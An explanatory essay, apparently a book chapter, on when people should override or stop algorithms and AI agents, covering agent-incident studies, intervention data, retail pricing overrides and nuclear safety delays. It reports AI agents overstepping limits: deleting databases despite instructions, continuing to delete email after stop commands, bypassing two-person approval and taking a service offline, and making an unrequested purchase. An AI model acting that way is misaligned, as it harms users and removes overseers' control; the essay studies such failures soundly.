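An overseer in this position may still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the overseer absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation. This is a serious problem for the argument from responsibility, which says that an off switch makes it fair to hold someone responsible. A company can give an overseer a switch that is almost impossible to use well, so that there is someone to blame.

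Supporters of the off switch can reply that these failures call for better oversight. The Polish employment service controlled its advisers' workload and training and the attitude of its managers. Without the formal right to override, an adviser who noticed an obvious mistake could not have corrected it even with enough time. The power to shut the system down was also useful to the Polish government, which eventually decided to scrap the system. A minister can end a programme because it is going badly as a whole, without having to spot the error in each case.

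This reply shows that the right is worth having once a system is in use, but it doesn't address Green's point that the right can help get a bad system adopted. If an agency accepts an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected because staff can override it, and the staff then correct almost nothing, the people it judges are worse off than if the agency had rejected it.

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review. This is compatible with a permanent off switch. For example, an employment office could slip 100 cases with known errors into its advisers' ordinary work. If the advisers corrected only five, the office should judge the algorithm almost as if it ran alone, but it would have no reason to take away the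 override power that let them correct those five.

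## Whether stopping AI agents spoils their work

An AI agent carries out tasks of several steps for a person, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program or booking a trip through several websites. No published study appears to have measured how often people stop an agent that would have finished the job correctly. But studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often people step in, why, and what happens when they can't. These give some idea of whether the findings about judges, buyers and forecasters also apply to people using agents.

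Stopping an agent, like any shutdown, loses the steps that would have followed, but it can also leave work half-finished. Suppose an agent is moving 500 of a program's files to a new folder and updating every link to them. If the user stops it after 300 files, the program may not run, although it would have worked with either the old layout or the new one. But the user can often restart the agent within a minute, so many needless stops probably do very little harm.

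### Stops that fail or come too late

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built their taxonomy of agent failures from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records, checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. For 200 of these incidents, they wrote short descriptions of what had failed, then grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 kinds of failure, several of which could occur in one incident. Two researchers then separately classified a fifth of the incidents and largely agreed.

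They also coded each incident by the agent's autonomy at the time. Autonomy was low if a person was involved in everything the agent did, and high if the agent worked on its own between check-ins. About 65% of the incidents were low-autonomy. Many of these involved chatbots and voice assistants, so the collection covers much more than agents that write code or handle files.

Three of the 12 kinds of failure are about limiting or stopping an agent:

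| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |

In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting the email of a director of AI alignment at Meta and continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

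These cases involve too little human control, not harmful overrides. But a database of harms, like a set of accident reports, leaves out needless stops. If the Meta director had stopped her agent while it was correctly filing newsletters, no journalist would have reported it. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly documented failures and do not measure how common each kind is.

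### Controls between delegation and shutdown

Wang and colleagues found that users could easily give an agent authority but had almost no way to limit it afterwards. Companies had the same problem with their own products. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature. After a journalist could not steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary searches, Microsoft eventually capped the length of every conversation.

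Some users tried to set narrower limits through typed instructions. One founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted his company's database. A typed instruction doesn't prevent an agent from deleting data the way removing its permission would.

Switching off a whole agent is a wasteful way to prevent one kind of mistake. An office agent might do 200 jobs a week, 20 of which involve deleting files, and get only two of the deletions wrong. Switching it off for that week would prevent the two mistakes but also stop the 198 jobs it would have done correctly.

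| Control | Wrong deletions prevented | Right jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the agent off | 2 | 198 |
| Remove its permission to delete files | 2 | 18 |
| Approve each deletion, with one good deletion refused by mistake | 2 | 1 |

All three controls prevent the same harm, but the shutdown loses 11 times as many correct jobs as the ban on deletions. If a manager has only an off switch, using it may be her best choice. The design is then mainly at fault for the loss, as it is when a machine operator has to bypass a guard to see his work.

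Narrower permissions can also prevent mistakes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been allowed only to report prices, he would have received a list. An undo function helps too, because users have less reason to stop an agent whose mistakes they can reverse. But designers have to plan for undo in advance. A Google coding agent wiped a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

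None of these controls is certain to work. The approval step in the table assumes that the reviewer catches both errors, and an agent may also get round the check. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it skip the two-person approval required for certain changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, so they expect that giving an agent less freedom would change how it fails rather than eliminate its failures.

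### Why people step in

Incident records begin with a harm, so they provide little evidence about ordinary use. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent's help, producing a dataset of 400 sessions called CowCorpus. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent at any point, take some steps themselves and hand control back. On average, participants took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they had chosen.

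They had three main reasons for stepping in:

- **The agent had made a mistake or got stuck.** It might have clicked the wrong item, for example, or repeated the same useless action.
- **The agent was not doing what they wanted.** Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes people had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realised this only when they saw the agent choosing.
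- **The website was too difficult for the agent.** People took over to deal with drop-down menus and the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

Some people also stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. These stops are the most likely to be needless, but Guo and colleagues did not test what the agent would have done next. In the toothpaste case, by contrast, the user overrode the agent based on private information. An agent has no information about which brand a user likes unless she provides it or the agent has a record of her past purchases.

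Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles according to how often, how much and how late they stepped in, and whether they handed control back. "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in. "Hands-on" users did so often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and briefly, then let the agent continue, while "takeover" users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. A takeover loses all of the agent's remaining work, while a collaborative intervention loses only a step or two. The grouping is tentative because the study had only 20 participants.

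The researchers then trained AI models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. A rule that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3%, because users intervened at only about one step in seven. The reported improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points is relative to the same models before training, when they were right 24% and 18% of the time.

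The F1 score is a fairer test. It combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted, and a perfect model scores 1. The best trained model scored 0.30, the best commercial model without this training scored 0.29, and a rule that always predicted an intervention scored 0.26. Predicting when a particular person would step in was still very difficult.

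Even so, people liked an agent that used these predictions to decide when to ask for help. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier version. But only four of the 16 had used both versions, and participants were not randomly assigned to versions. The ratings covered things such as effort, speed and sense of control, so they do not show whether the tasks turned out better.

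### How often people interrupt

Company records cover far more people than CowCorpus, but in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. New users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

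Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more often because they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, while new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users are more impatient or watch more closely.

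Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements.

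A user who already has the help she needs loses nothing by stopping the agent, but one who stops a slow agent could lose more, because it may have been about to finish. If harmful stops are common, many of them are probably among the 17% in which the agent was slow, but the records can't show what the agent would have done.

Software can correct some of the errors that lead people to interrupt agents. In a live test, *Wink* (2026), a system that automatically steers coding agents back on course, reduced the number of times engineers stepped in per session by 4.2%.

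*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. These users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns. They objected after another 45.7%, about ten times as many, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that something had failed.

The same study gives weak evidence that stopping an agent can spoil its work. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions rated least successful, and one of the most common failures was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. However, an AI model gave the ratings, and it would probably give a low score to any session that ended with nothing, whether the user had stopped a promising attempt or a hopeless one. The 50 sessions are also less than 0.3% of the total.

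Other company figures suggest that human involvement often goes with better results. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that in June 2026 about a third of single-turn conversations led to a proposed code change, compared with more than four in five of those with at least 12 turns. The share of proposals that users accepted into the project was only somewhat lower in the longer conversations, at 59% compared with 67%. But a user who gives up on a failing agent has a short conversation, so the extra turns may not have caused the better results. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Neither company separated useful interruptions from needless ones.

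### Agents with and without human help

Testing whether interruptions help requires comparing an agent working alone with the same agent under human supervision. The best-known summary of such comparisons predates most of today's agents. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall below that standard when the AI was the better one and exceed it when the person was. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain.

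This pattern fits the break-even rule. But most of these experiments gave people an AI system's advice on a single decision. Writing a program with an agent involves both creating something and making a long series of decisions, so it is hard to say whether the finding on creation or the finding on decisions applies.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) compares agents working alone in a programming editor with agents working alongside a person who could take over at any time. Takeovers improved results for both AI models tested, especially the weaker one. On one level of task, the weaker model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and its average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help helped much less, because it rarely asked.

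An agent that fails 93% of the time does almost no correct work that a person could spoil by intervening, so this test strongly favours human intervention. The person also did part of the task, so some of the gain may only show that people could do what the agent could not. A test with the much more capable agents of late 2026 could give a very different result.

The largest field experiment took place at the online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled certain routine chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the Carnegie Mellon group, analysed the 680,676 resulting chats in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. With the agent, chats were shorter on average, but customers rated the routine ones substantially lower.

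Human takeovers preserved the quality of service when monitoring software flagged a problem that the AI agent couldn't solve. Takeovers worked less well when the software flagged an upset customer. By then the customer's frustration had built up, and workers made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers who took over earlier, on their own judgement, limited the damage better.

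This suggests that some of the supervisors' interventions came too late. But the experiment did not randomize when supervisors took over, and they may have picked chats that were easier to rescue. Pay could also have affected their effort, since they earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but were paid only by volume for the ones the agent could handle. Most importantly, the experiment had no group of chats in which the agent worked without a supervisor, so it cannot show how many chats the takeovers improved or spoiled.

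Supervisors can also be too quick to stop an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to complete eight online tasks alone and to supervise recordings of Operator doing eight others. Each website contained a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two.

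The supervisors avoided the tricks partly by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending a task early prevents the agent from falling for a later trick, but it also leaves the task unfinished. Tang and colleagues measured how often people avoided the tricks, but did not report how many of the tasks the supervisors ended would have been completed safely by the agent.

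The closest thing to a direct count comes from *Q-OIL* (2026), a robotics study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing. The researchers used a reference model of each task to estimate whether the human's action or the robot's was better. The human's was better in 52% to 70% of corrections and no improvement in the rest. Judging each movement separately is a strict test, because an awkward first movement may lead to a better result. The robot was also still learning, and people supervising an office agent that edits documents may make quite different mistakes.

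Software agents should be easier to study than judges or train crews. A company could copy an agent and its files when someone stopped it, let the copy finish in isolation, and ask reviewers to compare the two results without telling them which was which. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses part of this method, comparing interrupted and uninterrupted runs of a web agent on the same task. The interruptions in that study were changes to the user's request, but researchers could use the same design to test needless stops. The method would work less well for an agent that deals with customers, because nobody can replay a customer's reaction.

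### Whether agents push people out of oversight

Some researchers think the greater danger is that people will stop agents too rarely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can review. Users get tired, approve requests out of habit and, as Bainbridge warned, lose practice at the work. If a company then trains its agents on those approvals, it may reward plans for being easy to approve rather than for being right.

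Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent support for the same view.

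Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct, or they may have been paying less attention, so the fall in interventions is not necessarily a good sign.

Mitchell and colleagues address the likely objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. The difference is real, but some of their evidence for declining skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and they describe the training problem only as a potential one.

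More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automatic check as a replacement for these requests. Even so, such a large fall within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

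When the agent presents a whole plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is probably easier to judge than a single technical command, and rejecting it early wastes less work.

Users can also let most dangerous commands through while refusing mostly safe ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 permission requests are dangerous, and that users refuse 13.6% of those, as the testers did. They would stop one or two dangerous commands. But users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 requests, so more than 28 of the refusals would be of safe commands. The refusals would do more good than harm only if stopping a dangerous command prevented more than about 21 times the harm caused by refusing a safe one. That is easily true if the command would have deleted a database and the refusal wastes a minute, but not if the mistake would have been simple to undo.

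## Filtering, limiting and delaying overrides

Designers can prevent some harmful overrides by removing the reason for them, as when a milling machine has a safe set-up mode or Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to pull up. But some people will still override a system that is working well, and some of their overrides will be valuable. Companies, regulators and researchers have therefore also tried filtering, limiting or delaying overrides, so that people reverse fewer correct decisions without losing too many useful corrections.

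### Filtering overrides at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando uses an algorithm to set a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country, revised weekly. The algorithm uses a forecast of unit sales at each of 15 discount levels to look for the discounts that will bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after a range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm only by lowering a price, and their discount applies in every country.

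These managers may notice that a style has gone out of fashion before the sales figures show it. But a discount that is necessary in one country may be a waste of money in another. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Zalando could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. For each override, the researchers compared the profit margin that the company's software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price. They then ranked the overrides by the difference, so an override ranked low if the software predicted that the manager's price would do badly by comparison.

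The first experiment included only the worst-ranked half of overrides, to limit the commercial risk. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers sorted the products into groups of close substitutes and blocked the managers' overrides in a random half of the groups. They kept substitutes together because a shopper who finds one black dress too expensive may buy another, which would distort a comparison between the two. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour.

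Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%. Revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. Percentage changes in profit can be very large when profit starts near zero, and one half of the sample would have lost money at the managers' prices. The ranking had some predictive value within the sample, since the gain from blocking was 58% smaller for the better-ranked half than for the worse-ranked half.

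The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Profit across the whole range did not change significantly, but managers had overridden only about 7% of prices. The table shows the effects on the products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Which overrides Zalando blocked | Prices | Revenue | Profit |
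|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worst-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: best-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The last row is strong evidence against banning overrides, because blocking the best-ranked ones reduced Zalando's profit on those products by about a third. The evidence that the worst-ranked overrides do harm is less consistent. Blocking them raised profit by 237% in one experiment and by an uncertain 11% in the other, although both blocked the worst half of the same ranking. The experiments covered different sets of countries, which may explain part of the difference.

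Both experiments were also too short to show what happened to the clothes that Zalando didn't sell. Suppose a jacket costs the company €40. At the manager's price of €45, it sells 100 in two weeks and makes a profit of €500. At the algorithm's price of €60, it sells 35 and makes €700. But if it later has to clear the other 65 at €35, it loses €325 on them, and its total profit falls to €375. The algorithm takes stock levels into account, so waiting may have been the right choice, but two weeks of profit isn't enough to tell.

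Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. Random assignment limits how much their interests could have affected the results, and the finding that some managers beat the algorithm is unfavorable to the company's software. But the paper gives profits only as percentages, so outsiders can't tell how much money was at stake.

### When an algorithm judges its critics

Zalando's software sometimes predicted a good result from overriding its own price. Huelden and colleagues think this happened because of safety limits on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. The software may forecast a better result from a bigger discount than these limits allow, and a manager can exceed them. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, many of the best-ranked overrides are changes that the forecast supports and only a safety limit prevents, so Zalando could get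 some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

The explanation also implies that a filter based on the system's own forecast is least reliable when a manager has the best reason to override. Suppose a scandal makes a brand of trainers almost unsellable overnight. The forecast relies on past sales, so it still predicts good sales at full price. A manager who cuts the price by 40% knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, but the software would predict a needless loss and block her.

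Such cases were too rare to spoil the ranking in the experiments, but they could become common if the forecast developed a fault. A company could guard against this by letting through a random 5% of the overrides that the filter would block and checking how they turned out. It could also let each manager insist on, say, ten overrides a month.

Managers may behave differently once they know about a filter. A manager whose 30% discount is blocked might try 25% and then 20% until one gets through, or might stop looking for mispriced products. The managers didn't know about the experiments, so the results can't show either effect.

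### Showing people how they are doing

A milder approach leaves people free to override but changes what they see. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied managers who set prices for end-of-season sales at the fashion chain Zara. Zara gave them software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised sale revenue by 5.8%. The managers' bonuses also depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly. But in the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted only 61% of the recommendations, and franchise managers accepted 46%.

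Managers often cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone. Before they had the software, they usually cut a price if the stock would not run out by the end of the sale. But selling everything can bring in less money. A shop that sells 80 of its 100 shirts at €20 takes €1,600, while one that sells all 100 at €15 takes only €1,500. The software still displayed the date when stock would run out, as the old weekly reports had. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the software for each week later that this date fell.

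In summer 2011, Zara added a score to the display that showed revenue from the sale as a percentage of the stock's value at full price, but this had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers accepted the recommendations. In summer 2012, it added each manager's own score for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance rate then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own shops. A manager probably can't judge a score of 43 until she sees that she scored 48 a year earlier.

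This was not a randomised experiment, because Zara changed everyone's display at the same time. The comparison group was the managers of Zara's own shops, who had helped to design the changes. Acceptance rose most among the franchise managers who had previously accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell among those who had accepted the most. Some of that pattern is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move closer to the average next time, but that would not explain the rise in the overall average.

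A higher acceptance rate is also not a benefit in itself. The display encouraged managers to aim for revenue, but it did not show them which of their overrides were mistakes. Sale revenue improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study can't show how much the display contributed. The main advantage of this approach is that it does little harm if it fails, because managers can still reject a bad recommendation.

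### Making people give reasons

Amazon put more pressure on its retail managers, who decided what to stock and negotiated prices with brands. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, Amazon named its programme to automate this work "Hands off the Wheel" in 2015. Senior leaders soon set high targets for the share of actions staff would leave entirely to the system.

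Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, reports that managers could at first override the algorithm easily. For example, if a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign, they could order more stock than the algorithm had. As the algorithms improved, Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides. Managers had to justify them, and the push to automate made managers reluctant to try.

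Elaine Kwon, a former Amazon manager, told Bloomberg that the automated model was better. But the article doesn't report how many overrides Amazon prevented or how they would have turned out. The article is therefore good evidence that a company can suppress overrides, but weak evidence that doing so improves decisions. Amazon also saved a lot of its managers' time, which the break-even rule does not count.

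Requiring a reason can discourage overrides in two ways. Writing one takes time, so a manager may skip a change that would earn $5 but still make one that would earn $5,000. Discouraging small changes could be useful, since staff who adjusted company forecasts made small changes in the wrong direction more often than large ones. But a written reason makes it easier to blame the manager if the override goes wrong.

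McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a mathematical model to show why blame can prevent good overrides. Suppose a system recommends against ordering extra stock. If the manager follows the recommendation and demand turns out to be high, the company loses *a* in missed sales. If she orders the stock and it doesn't sell, the company loses *b*, and she also suffers a personal cost *d* for having rejected the recommendation. She will order only if her estimate of the chance that the stock won't sell is no higher than

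*a / (a + b + d)*

If *a* is $1,000 and *b* is $3,000, the company would want her to order the extra stock whenever that chance is 25% or less. But if the blame, *d*, is as bad for her as losing another $4,000, her own limit is 12.5%. A manager who has heard about an advertising campaign and puts the chance at 20% will leave the order unchanged, even though the extra stock would gain the company $200 on average. The model does not show how large *d* is in real companies.

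The reasons managers give for overrides can also help a company improve the system. If 50 managers write "advertising campaign", the designers know to include campaigns in the forecast. TheWrap describes how Amazon's software once produced a bad forecast for white socks, which should have been easy to predict. A review found that the system had 58,000 colour categories, partly because of spelling mistakes, and the forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the categories. Somebody had to notice that the forecast looked wrong, and staff who have learned not to override the system may be less likely to check.

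Amazon seems to have had a similar dispute in its warehouses more recently. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自動化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, describes managers ignoring software that assigned workers to jobs and asking engineers to turn off the automation. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers complained that the software moved workers away from urgent tasks and didn't account for individual strengths. Internal documents reportedly described a plan for the system to enforce its decisions. Amazon disputes this account and says the software is on trial in a few warehouses, where managers still make the final decision.

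An override hides what would have happened without it, which makes an algorithm's accuracy harder to measure. Zalando solved this problem by blocking overrides for a random sample of products for two weeks. Amazon could likewise enforce its algorithm's decisions on randomly chosen shifts, without taking the power to override away from everyone. The argument in one of the documents that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions is therefore only partly right.

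Strict limits can also lead people to hide their overrides, which makes the overrides harder to learn from. Some warehouses had altered time records to hide hours and had exploited loopholes in the system, according to reports on the internal documents.

### Delaying overrides in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators limit what operators can do in the first minutes of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, contains two requirements that are easy to confuse.

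Under the "30-minute rule", if a fault develops quickly, the safety systems should start automatically and keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help. They therefore need enough capacity, such as a large enough supply of cooling water. The rule still allows operators to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or to try to repair one that has failed.

Under a separate requirement, operators should not be able to disable or turn down a correctly working safety system during the 30 minutes while the signal that triggered it continues. ONR also quotes a rule from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association that a reactor's protection system must not prevent operators from taking correct actions. Operators can therefore add cooling at any time, but can't cut it off while the plant's instruments show that it is needed.

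ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, which assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. The 30 minutes start when the control room first indicates that a safety system is needed. ONR expects new plants to follow the principle as far as is reasonably practicable, and judges older ones case by case.

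A half-hour delay might have been long enough at Davis-Besse, where the crew took about 20 minutes to realise what was happening. But the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to stop the leak, so they might still have cut the emergency cooling after a half-hour delay. A lock that lasted as long as the warning signal would have been more useful, provided the low pressure kept the signal on. ONR's general principle that operators should not be able to cancel a correct safety action has no time limit.

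The drawback is that the signal may be wrong. If a faulty sensor showed low pressure in an intact reactor, the pumps might overfill the circuit and damage equipment, though that is less harmful than a core meltdown. On the Boeing 737 MAX, delaying an override of the automation was more dangerous than allowing it, and a rule that made the pilots wait even a few minutes would have made a crash certain.

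Sometimes a quick human response is safe. ONR says a plant may rely on a crane driver, for example, to act within the 30 minutes. The driver is already paying attention, few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop the crane. In a reactor accident, however, operators may have to choose between actions that could each make matters worse.

A delay also has to be hard to bypass, or people in a hurry will get round it, as the crew of the steam locomotive Tangmere got round its automatic brakes.

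### Advice that allows for overrides

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that companies designing advice should consider which advice people will follow and whether it will improve their decisions. Companies usually design advice to be right as often as possible, as if people will follow all of it.

Suppose ten job applicants look identical to a company's software. Five are engineers, all of them good. The other five applied for sales jobs, and only one of them is good. Six of the ten are good, so the most accurate advice the software can give is to hire all ten. But the manager knows which applicants are engineers and would hire them without advice. She needs help with the sales applicants, and she should reject four of those five.

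| Advice | What the manager does | Right decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hire all ten | Follows it | 6 |
| Reject all ten | Follows it | 4 |
| Reject all ten | Hires the engineers anyway | 9 |

The advice to reject everyone is worse if she follows it blindly, but much better if she overrides it for the engineers.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the software had data on the applicant's personality type. Participants also knew that all the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Without advice, participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With the advice that was most accurate on its own, they were right 76.2% of the time, about the same as the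 software alone. With advice designed for the sales and communications applicants, they were right 81.6% of the time.

Another version gave ordinary advice but withheld it for some personality types, and participants were right 78.8% of the time. A fourth version combined both ideas and should in theory have been the best, with one mistake in 25 decisions, but participants were right only 80.1% of the time. They may have found it too complicated. In their earlier paper, McLaughlin and Spiess give another reason to withhold advice when the software's prediction is uncertain, which is that nobody can be blamed for rejecting a recommendation they never received.

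The experiment was unusually favourable to tailored advice because its designers knew exactly what the participants knew. A real company would have to infer what its managers know from their decisions, which might change whenever the advice did. Participants also needed to understand the advice. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 got at least one question about it wrong. In that group, the differences between the versions of the advice were mostly too uncertain to interpret.

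Tailored advice also becomes dangerous if people stop overriding it. A manager who is tired, or afraid of having to justify an override, might reject the engineers as advised. So a company can't safely combine tailored advice with rules that discourage overrides.

### Choosing a limit

The proposals give the final decision to different people or systems, and they fail in different ways.

| Proposal | Who decides | If the system is wrong | Where it is unsuitable |
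|---|---|---|---|
| Filter overrides | The filter | It may block the correction | Where one blocked correction could be disastrous |
| Show results | The person | She can still correct it | In emergencies, where it comes too late to help |
| Require reasons | The person, who risks blame | She may be afraid to correct it | Where she has no time to explain |
| Remove permission | The system | The error continues until someone changes the system | Where errors are severe or hard to reverse |
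| Delay overrides | The system, then the person | The error continues during the delay | Where waiting could cause serious harm |
| Tailor the advice | The person | She can still correct it | Where people follow advice without thinking |

A filter on overrides suits Zalando because a bad price costs a limited amount of money and can be changed the following week. The company also sets thousands of prices, so it can measure whether the filter works. An air-defence crew would need the power to stop a mistaken launch even if the software rated their override as poor. A filter for people supervising AI agents would be premature, since models cannot yet reliably predict when users will step in, let alone whether they should.

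Another option is to limit the size of an override. People in forecasting experiments were more willing to use a model they could adjust slightly. But a small adjustment does not help a manager who knows a product has become unsellable, or an operator who needs to stop a machine completely.

The nuclear rules suggest a more selective approach of letting people add protection freely and restricting only its removal. This works where everyone agrees which action is protective. People may disagree about that in a bail hearing, because jail might protect the public but harms a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble.

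A designer could let users pause an AI agent instantly but delay discarding its work. If the agent is moving 500 files, for example, it could pause after the current file, and the software could keep a record of the remaining steps for a day. This would let users who stopped the agent by mistake resume the job, without making those with a good reason to stop it wait.
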